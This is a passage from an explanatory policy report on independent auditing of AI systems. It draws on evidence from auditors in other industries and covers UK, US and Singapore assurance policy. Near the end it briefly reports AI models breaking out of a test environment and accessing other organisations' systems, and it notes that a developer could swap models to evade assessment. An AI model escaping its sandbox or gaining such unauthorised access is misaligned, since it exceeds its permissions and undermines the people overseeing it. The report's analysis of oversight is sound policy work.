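Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, large business customers and an industry-wide levy. They find little evidence on how well these alternatives work and don't recommend one. Having customers pay would work well for a bank that wants to know whether an AI agent is reliable, because the bank loses money if the auditor is wrong. It would work less well for catastrophic risks, because each customer could wait for another to pay.

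Making auditors liable for careless work would help victims and discourage leniency. Hadfield and Clark note that credit rating agencies were deliberately shielded from liability for errors in their ratings. But liability does little if the auditor is tiny. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR, one of the best-known testers of frontier models, has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research has about 15 to 20. Neither could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. If they were liable for one, they might refuse to audit the riskiest developers.

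People outside the contract are the hardest to protect, because they don't buy the system, the audit or the insurance. Kalkar and colleagues complain that American proposals concentrate on catastrophes at frontier companies and neglect everyday harms, which depend on how an organisation uses a model. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a CV-screening tool may never learn that the tool has a certificate. The developer and the employer could both be happy with an audit that didn't cover bias, so a legislature or regulator would have to require that it did.

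## What happened when other industries relied on private certifiers?

Private certifiers have made some industries safer and missed fatal faults in others. In the best experiment, factory auditors in India reported far more honestly once the factories stopped choosing and paying them and someone rechecked their work. Elsewhere, certifiers gave seals to bad websites and approved a company that was filling breast implants with the wrong silicone. In most of these cases somebody could measure the harm, which is often impossible with AI.

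### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit an independent environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licences for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

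Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

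1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

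The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, which showed how honestly the ordinary auditors had reported.

Auditors under the old system were not honest. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the legal limit and only 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were above the limit. Careless measurement would not produce so many readings that just pass, so the auditors must have made many of them up. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

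The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from recruiting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

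The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit afterwards. These plants risked the harshest penalties from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for plants just over the limit.

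This experiment is the best evidence for the proposal that AI companies should pay into a common fund that assigns their auditors. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how well any one of them would work alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another, since back-checks do little if a plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and higher pay does little if nobody checks the work. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

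Gujarat adopted much of the system across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits which plant. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, the state also introduced set fees and back-checks by academic auditors. 3ie attributes the reform partly to broad agreement, even among the factories and auditors, that the old system was failing. AI developers may be harder to persuade. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the trial cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but most of those benefits went to the public through cleaner air and water.

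### Trust seals on websites

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an American company that certified their privacy practices for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

The study used data on about half a million of the most popular websites, collected by software from the company SiteAdvisor. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also looked for spyware by installing the sites' downloadable programs on separate virtual computers.

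| | With TRUSTe seal | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Untrustworthy share | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and when he limited the comparison to sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

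TRUSTe's seal probably attracted dubious sites, which had more to gain from looking respectable, rather than making any site worse. TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied largely on what applicants said about themselves and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints from the public and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known for installing itself without users' consent.

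A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, had stricter entry requirements and appeared to do better, with only three untrustworthy sites among 287. Three is too few to prove much, and the advantage disappeared among sites with forms or downloads. The stricter checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates. It later closed the scheme to new applicants.

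TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version of the study came out, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. One reasonable objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules were about privacy, so a site could follow the rules and still fail the tests. Another is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

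But TRUSTe's defence of its rigour later became less convincing. The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, approved a final order against the company over allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation, so for years it relied on reviews that it later alleged had often not taken place.

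### Do management certificates change anything?

Nobody has yet measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm, but there is better evidence on OHSAS 18001, an older standard for managing health and safety at work. It too required companies to have certain procedures, without setting an injury rate they had to achieve.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury figures for individual American workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. TRUSTe's web seal instead tended to attract less trustworthy sites, perhaps because getting the seal took less work than passing a safety audit.

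The researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury numbers changed. They estimate that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%. This is encouraging for AI management standards, though matching can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a company might seek a certificate just after hiring a manager who cares about safety, and that manager might have reduced injuries without the certificate.

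*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) studied the ISO 9001 quality management standard at nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were much less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries did not fall.

Together, these studies suggest that a management standard mostly improves the things it requires managers to work on. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide which AI risks matter, so it may do more to reduce faults that companies already look for, such as wrong answers about bills, than faults they haven't thought of.

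### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Electric lighting was causing fires in American cities in the 1890s, and fire insurers paid for the damage. In 1894 insurers in Chicago began funding a small testing laboratory run by William Merrill, an electrical engineer. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, and tested products such as wires, switches and fire doors. Its inspectors also visited factories to check that goods on the production line matched the samples that had passed.

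The insurers had good reason to want strict tests, because they would pay for any fire a bad product caused. They could also compare the laboratory's judgements with the insurance claims they received. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' funding, which created the usual conflict of interest, but the insurers remained involved for decades.

The law gradually came to rely on this private work. Many local electrical codes call for approved equipment, and federal workplace rules require approval for many products. In 1988 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, set up a programme to recognise testing laboratories, which opened the work to UL's competitors and let the government check UL and its competitors alike.

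UL is the most successful of these cases, though it is hard to say how many fires it prevented, because wiring, building methods and fire brigades all improved in the same period. It also made mistakes. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a large maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had deceived UL to get many of its products approved. Builders had already installed millions of the company's breakers, and a breaker that fails to cut the current can let a wire overheat and start a fire.

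AI has no equivalent of those Chicago insurers yet, since many insurers are excluding it from their policies.

### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Under EU law it needed approval from a notified body, and it chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. The approved documents described medical-grade silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial gel.

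TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Staff later described hiding the evidence before the auditors came. The auditors never tested an implant or examined the company's purchasing records, which could have shown that it was buying far too little approved silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, at least 300,000 women had the implants.

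A German authority had designated TÜV Rheinland and was responsible for supervising it, but EU law at the time did not clearly require the certifier to do more than it did. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers of this kind, called notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeals court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

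The EU tightened supervision in 2013 and then replaced its medical device law. Under the new regulation, which has applied since 2021, a notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. Experts from the Commission and other countries also join the national authority when it assesses a notified body.

Legislators carried over only part of this into the AI Act. Its Annex VII requires periodic audits and lets the notified body run extra tests during them, but it does not require surprise visits. The omission matters because a developer can swap a model more easily than a manufacturer can swap silicone. The developer could submit one version for assessment and give customers another, and an auditor who only read documents would not notice.

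### Boeing's own staff as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers do part of its certification work because they have far more engineers than it does. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could make findings on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of these Boeing employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

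The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about it. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

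The FAA has used delegation for most of the history of commercial flight, and flying became very safe over that time, which defenders of delegation can cite in its favor. The FAA could not have checked every part of the aircraft on its own. But to oversee the work properly, it needed to know which parts were new and dangerous, and it relied on Boeing for that information.

Congress kept delegation but changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and it must review new safety-critical features before it delegates decisions about them. Managers who interfere with those employees can face penalties.

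The 737 MAX is the closest of these cases to frontier AI. The plane contained new software, Boeing changed that software after officials had formed their view of it, and few people outside the company understood how it could fail.

### Auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, hid large debts from its investors and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen therefore risked losing both kinds of business if it challenged Enron's accounts.

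Accounting firms mostly supervised one another through peer review. A few weeks after Enron collapsed, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte, one of its competitors. Each big firm had a reason not to be too harsh, because another would soon be reviewing it.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC, a US financial regulator. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The Act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it made independent directors, instead of executives, responsible for hiring the auditor.

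But the company being audited still pays its auditor. Three former SEC chairs asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress only required audit firms to rotate the partner in charge.

In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the PCAOB found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB picks many of the riskier ones to inspect. A badly supported opinion can also still be correct. Still, such a high rate after two decades of inspections suggests that an overseer can find weak audits more easily than it can eliminate them.

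Inspections also work only if auditors can't predict them. Former PCAOB employees gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG used the lists to improve its files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors and UL's engineers had a big advantage over anyone who audits AI today, because they knew what to measure and could measure it again later.

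| What the auditor checks | Does it stay the same afterwards? | Are the ways it can fail well known? | Can anyone count the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution | It varies from day to day | Yes, with a legal limit for each pollutant | Yes, with instruments |
| Circuit breakers | Yes, if the factory keeps to the design | Yes | Largely, from fires and insurance claims |
| Breast implants | Yes, if the maker is honest | Largely | Yes, but often years later |
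| An AI customer-service agent | No, developers update it often | Partly | Partly, if customers complain |
| A frontier AI model | No | No | Not for catastrophes that haven't happened |

Back-checks should also work well for narrow tests of AI systems. If an auditor reports that an AI agent handled 96% of emergency calls correctly, a second laboratory can run the same test on the same version, probably for less money than sending engineers back to a factory. The developer would have to keep that version available because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also want an AI version of the PCAOB, which could organise the back-checks.

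The lesson of PIP also applies to AI. An assessor could buy access to an AI product as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer, and compare its answers with those of the version that passed assessment. This would catch a developer that had swapped models, but not a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

The accuracy bonus is much harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, the college staff could measure the pollution again and treat their reading as the truth. If two competent laboratories disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the government can't take a similar measurement to decide which of them to pay more. The government could reward laboratories for agreeing with each other, but then they would have a reason to copy the most common answer instead of reporting something unexpected.

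Random assignment is also harder when there are few companies. Gujarat had 473 plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one surely would at a frontier developer. An auditor who stays for several years will understand the company better but also have more time to become friendly with its staff.

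The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity once it had an honest report. An honest audit of a frontier model would achieve much less in Britain today, because a developer can legally release a model that the government's testers consider dangerous.

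## How is the UK trying to build an AI assurance market?

The British government wants companies to buy independent checks of their AI but does not generally require them to. It aims to improve the supply of checks through better-trained assessors, more reliable tests and easier access to the systems being checked. In September 2025 it decided to start by making AI assurance a profession, with a code of ethics and eventually a register. By December 2026 a consortium was drafting the code, a new public centre was studying how to measure AI, and UKAS had begun to accredit firms that certify AI management systems.

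### Two roadmaps and a market study

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, published Britain's first AI assurance roadmap in December 2021. It called for a market of firms that check AI systems and a profession to staff those firms. The Labour government that replaced the Conservatives in 2024 kept the idea. That November the same unit, by then renamed and part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the first full study of the market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024).

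The study found too few buyers, too little good independent assurance on offer, and terms that meant different things in different industries and countries. To attract buyers, ministers promised a website of guidance and a free questionnaire, AI Management Essentials, that companies could use to assess how they manage AI. They hoped to build the questionnaire into government purchasing later. To improve supply, they promised a second roadmap by the end of 2024, but it came out in September 2025.

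The second roadmap lists four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. All four are mainly problems for suppliers. The list leaves out weak demand, which the market study had discussed first.

### What the 524 companies do

According to the market study, 524 companies supplied AI assurance in Britain in 2024. They employed about 12,600 people and produced £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly the value of what they sold minus what they paid for supplies. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, did the economic analysis. The count includes:

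- 225 AI developers;
- 182 diversified firms, which sell assurance among other things;
- 84 specialised firms, for which assurance is a core product;
- 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house.

It excludes universities and non-profits because they do not provide commercial services. It includes advice and training as well as technical tools, so a consultancy that helps managers write an AI policy counts the same as a firm that tests models by trying to make them fail.

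If an assurance market means independent firms that others pay to check AI, the figure of 524 companies is too high. Developers may be independent when they check other companies' systems, but the published figures do not separate this work from checks on their own systems, which are not independent. The 84 specialised firms are a safer count. They make up 16% of the companies but produce £360 million of the value added, more than a third. The diversified and in-house companies together employ 4% of the assurance workforce, or about 500 people across 215 companies, so assurance must be a sideline for most of them.

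The second roadmap makes the size of the market less clear because it gives two figures without explaining the difference: 524 companies in the minister's foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in the introduction.

DSIT suggests that developers outnumber specialists because developers can see how their models are built and what risks the models pose. Outside firms need developers' cooperation to get this information, and they cannot design good tests without it. However, members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from developers seeking a profit.

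However, the number of specialised firms is rising. An official 2023 study found only 17, though some of the increase may come from differences in how the two studies counted.

### The forecasts for 2035

The market study forecast that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years. Reaching that figure would take growth of roughly 18.5% a year from 2024. The main text says this could happen even if many of the barriers remain, but the minister's foreword makes it conditional on action.

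A year later the second roadmap raised the forecast to more than £18.8 billion, which requires growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The roadmap does not show the calculation, but it makes the forecast on the condition that "barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". The forecast depends on AI adoption because companies that use more AI are likely to buy more assurance. The case for the policy is slightly circular, since ministers want assurance to encourage AI adoption and also expect AI adoption to increase demand for assurance.

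Neither forecast measures quality. A market full of lenient auditors could also be worth £18.8 billion.

People in the field seem to treat the higher figure as a rough estimate. At the consortium's launch in June 2026, BCS repeated it, while techUK, a trade association for technology companies, spoke of sixfold growth, which fits the older forecast. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) brings the date forward to 2030, which would require the market to grow by more than 60% a year.

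### Quality, skills, information and innovation

On quality, the UK government found that people could already get certificates in AI assurance skills, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report that found 38% of the AI governance tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm. A company that buys such a tool might be worse off than one that buys nothing, because it would believe it had dealt with the problem.

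AI assurance has a skills problem because a good auditor needs to know about machine learning, law, standards and the industry in question. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that people who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategic skills, while those who assess the technology need a deeper knowledge of complex models. Firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive and of limited practical use, and newcomers have no clear way into the work.

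Access to information may be the hardest of the four problems to solve without a law. Depending on the job, an assessor might need the training data, the model's parameters, examples of its answers, records of updates, or only the company's policy documents. Suppose the energy supplier whose AI agent missed the signs of carbon monoxide hires someone to test its replacement. The supplier can hand over its chat logs, but the developer of the underlying model may refuse to explain how it trained the model. Companies worry about revealing commercial secrets and exposing private data that the assessor does not need.

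An assessor can use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment, to examine a system without exposing confidential material. The AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, have tried this. The government also wants guidelines on what clients should share. These would help clients who are willing to share information but do not know what to provide, though unwilling clients could ignore them.

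The roadmap says that assessors need new methods as AI becomes more capable, but that investors have little incentive to fund them and British researchers have few places to develop them with AI companies. It points to Singapore, which has paired assurance firms with companies that use generative AI. Britain's own earlier effort was a small competition that ended in March 2025 and gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias.

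### Why the government started with people

The government compared three ways to show that an assurance provider is good. For the energy supplier choosing someone to test its new agent, they would work like this:

| Route | What the supplier would learn | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The person doing the test has suitable skills and, if registered, has met a professional standard | Nobody has yet agreed which skills the job needs |
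| Certification of the assurance process | The test method follows a standard | Certification is slow and expensive, and good methods are still changing |
| Accreditation of the firm | UKAS has found the firm competent and impartial for a particular kind of work | Few standards exist for UKAS to assess firms against |

Officials chose the first route, certifying people, for the near term. They thought it could raise confidence in the firms that employ those people, and they considered the market too immature to get the full benefit of the other two. Processes are hard to certify because assurance firms often combine several methods in a bespoke service, and small firms might be unable to afford certification. The roadmap cites Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, as a warning because approval took an average of six months to a year and the cost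 put many companies off.

The government wants to go slowly even on certifying people. It thinks it may be too early for a regulated professional body, so the code of ethics will be voluntary and a certificate or register will come later, probably starting with auditors. Its model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a standard of competence for cybersecurity workers and recognises specialisms.

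Professional bodies welcomed the plan. BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* says the plan reflects long-standing recommendations from BCS members, and ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* praises its attention to independence, competence and ethics. Both organisations have an interest in the choice. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals and could well run one.

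The government's worry about certifying methods before experts agree on them is reasonable, but it also applies to certifying people. If experts disagree about how to test an AI agent for rare emergencies, an examiner cannot easily judge which candidates know how to do it. A profession can partly avoid this problem by testing judgement and general knowledge, as medicine does where doctors disagree about a treatment. But the energy supplier would then learn less from the certificate about the particular test it is buying.

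A more serious weakness is that the four barriers mostly concern assessors' ability to do good work rather than their incentive to do it. Gujarat's pollution auditors already had licences, but became honest only when their incentives changed. A British code of ethics can require auditors to be independent, but the roadmap doesn't change who chooses and pays them, or propose that anyone repeat a sample of their tests.

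The government left certification of AI products outside the scope of the roadmap without giving a reason, though it said its approach would complement such a scheme if one emerged. One likely reason is that a product certificate needs a pass mark, which most AI standards do not have. The energy supplier could hire a registered auditor from an accredited firm using a certified method and still not receive a recognised certificate that the agent itself is safe. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said that certificates and kitemarks helped them decide which technology to trust, but they are unlikely to look up an auditor's qualifications.

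### The consortium

Ministers announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, BCS leads the consortium, and the other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry.

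The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance professionals need;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who accept it;
- a description of the information that each kind of assessment requires;
- advice on data standards and on making British qualifications fit with foreign ones;
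- a plan for how the profession should grow and gain formal recognition.

Most of this work is preparation, so a buyer in December 2026 could not yet use any of it to choose an auditor. A year is also a short time to agree on what a new profession should know, though the consortium can borrow from cybersecurity, data science and internal audit.

The field is so small that some people hold several roles in it. Hall also advises NPL on AI. Smith is deputy chair of the British AI standards committee and runs a company that helps AI providers comply with the EU's AI Act. The government probably wanted them for their expertise, but the code's rules on independence will have to cover such overlaps.

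### The innovation fund and the measurement centre

In the roadmap, the government promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January 2026, according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the department awarded NPL a contract worth £10.5 million before tax to set up a centre and run it from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition.

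NPL called the centre "a cornerstone" of the fund. If the contract came out of the £11 million, only about £500,000 was left for everyone else. It is unclear from the announcements whether it did. In March, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed the fund and the centre as separate measures in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The promised open round does not seem to have taken place. Assurance firms may still get some of the money indirectly, since the centre's work includes helping companies develop and check new products, and NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* mentions future funding opportunities.

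There is a good case for spending most of the money on measurement. If one laboratory finds that an AI agent handles 96% of emergency chats correctly and another gets 88% for the same agent, a buyer can't tell whether the first was lenient or the two ran the test differently. Rechecking an auditor's work is useful only when competent laboratories get similar results. NPL's scientists specialise in this kind of problem, and the centre plans to develop repeatable methods whose results come with a stated uncertainty. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, adds that a buyer needs to know how far a result applies to its own data, staff and way of working.

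In the autumn, the centre was still choosing which problems to work on first. Its call for evidence closed on 9 October, and it officially launched on 10 November. Its budget averages about £2.6 million a year, which has to cover research, support for companies and coordination of the whole field.

The government's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies, could matter more to assurance firms. In a June debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund*, the government named trust, integrity and assurance as one of the fund's five priorities. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for the fund in October.

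### AISI's uncertain part

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes NPL and AISI as anchoring the work on innovation and measurement. AISI's part is much less clear than NPL's. It is not a founding member of the consortium, and the roadmap describes its work as focused on the security risks of advanced AI, not on assurance for every company that uses AI. But it has far more money. In October the Treasury gave it an extra £120 million, partly to develop technical standards.

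Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to use its expertise to support the commercial market. Other public institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, and a new British firm could build on it instead of writing its own. AISI could also help define what an assessor of AI in critical infrastructure must be able to do, and UKAS could then check firms against those requirements. This would fill part of the gap that made the government hesitate over accreditation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit and that the extra work could overstretch its technical staff.

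AISI's recent experience also shows that access to information is fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI lost its usual access for 17 days. A small commercial auditor has much less influence over a developer than the British state does.

### UKAS and the certifiers

UKAS has made the most visible progress. It formed a technical committee to decide how AI management systems should be certified, and hired specialists to help assess the certifiers. In September 2025, UKAS described several certifiers as close to accreditation, including BSI, Intertek, LRQA and Schellman. BSI later became the first to be accredited.

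A British company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can choose a certifier whose competence UKAS has checked. But this accreditation covers only the certification of management systems, so it does not extend to firms that attack models to find their weaknesses or to firms that audit recruitment software for bias.

The roadmap suggests that assurance firms could get their own management systems certified in the meantime, though this would be weak evidence that their tests find dangerous faults.

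### After the technology department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, with Labour still in power, and broke up DSIT, the department that had written the roadmap. According to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy, AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department.

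The fact sheet does not mention assurance. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reported that BCS was still waiting to hear which department the consortium would belong to. When NPL launched its centre in November, it gave the government's slot to a business department official responsible for AI adoption, which suggests that the business department now handles policy on the market. If so, the department trying to develop the market is separate from the one that controls the government's main body of AI testers.

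The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake that would make coordination harder. Coordination may suffer less because Narayan remained AI minister and now works across both departments. The work has continued, and *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a techUK paper published on 30 November, describes delivery of the roadmap as "well underway", though techUK is one of the organisations delivering it.

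### Would a legal duty work better?

Critics of the voluntary approach say that demand will stay weak until the law requires assurance, and that nobody will find out which assessors are good. The government's market study supports part of this. Only 44% of the 1,347 business leaders it surveyed were comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing British rules. Nearly all had heard of risk assessments, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red-teaming. Most buyers wanted assurance to protect their reputations. Some were looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on hiring tools, so foreign legislation was already creating demand that British law was not.

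Defenders of the UK's voluntary approach can point to the growth in specialised assurance firms, which happened without a British legal duty to obtain assurance. techUK also reports that investors, insurers and purchasing teams have started to ask for evidence of assurance. That is encouraging, but techUK's members include companies that sell assurance, and many other insurers are excluding AI from their cover.

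The market can probably grow without a law, although critics say it cannot. Their argument about quality is stronger, because a company that mainly wants to protect its reputation needs a reassuring report and has little reason to pay for a tough one.

The government replies that premature certification would suggest a consensus that does not exist. This is a strong argument against introducing compulsory certificates with fixed pass marks now. A broad duty would also send thousands of companies to assessors when ministers say the quality of those assessors is unclear, so it makes sense to train assessors and improve the tests first. But the argument is weaker against a narrower duty, such as requiring companies to have certain high-risk systems tested and to publish the method and results, because this would not imply that experts agree on a safe score. The roadmap also sets no date or criteria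 for deciding when the market is mature enough for stronger measures.

Public purchasing is a possible middle course. Buckley favours it, as do Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Buckley points out that most operators of critical infrastructure buy their AI, so the purchase is a good moment to demand evidence, which suppliers could reuse with other customers. She also wants regulators to publish shared expectations, so that an assurance firm knows what a water company and a rail operator will both accept. In 2024 ministers planned to put AI Management Essentials into purchasing rules, but that is a self-assessment, so it would not by itself create work for independent assessors.

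Government departments could go further in their own contracts by choosing the auditor themselves, instead of accepting a report from one the supplier picked, and by paying a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests. Neither step would require a new law or a fully established AI assurance profession.

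## What are the United States and Singapore building?

The United States is building its checks on frontier AI mainly from company promises and private standards, and a few states have added laws. In September 2026 six large companies promised the White House that outside auditors would assess their safety controls, but the promise does not define what makes an auditor independent. Singapore's government has been more experimental. To find out which tests work, it has paired testing firms with companies that already use AI.

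### Four promises at the White House

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

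1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

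The clause on hacking followed reports of incidents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment.

Banks and listed companies organise their controls in much the same way, with managers, a separate risk team, outside auditors and a board committee. But a listed company's auditor applies accounting rules that someone else wrote, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditor's work. The accord has no equivalent of the separate rule-writer or the PCAOB.

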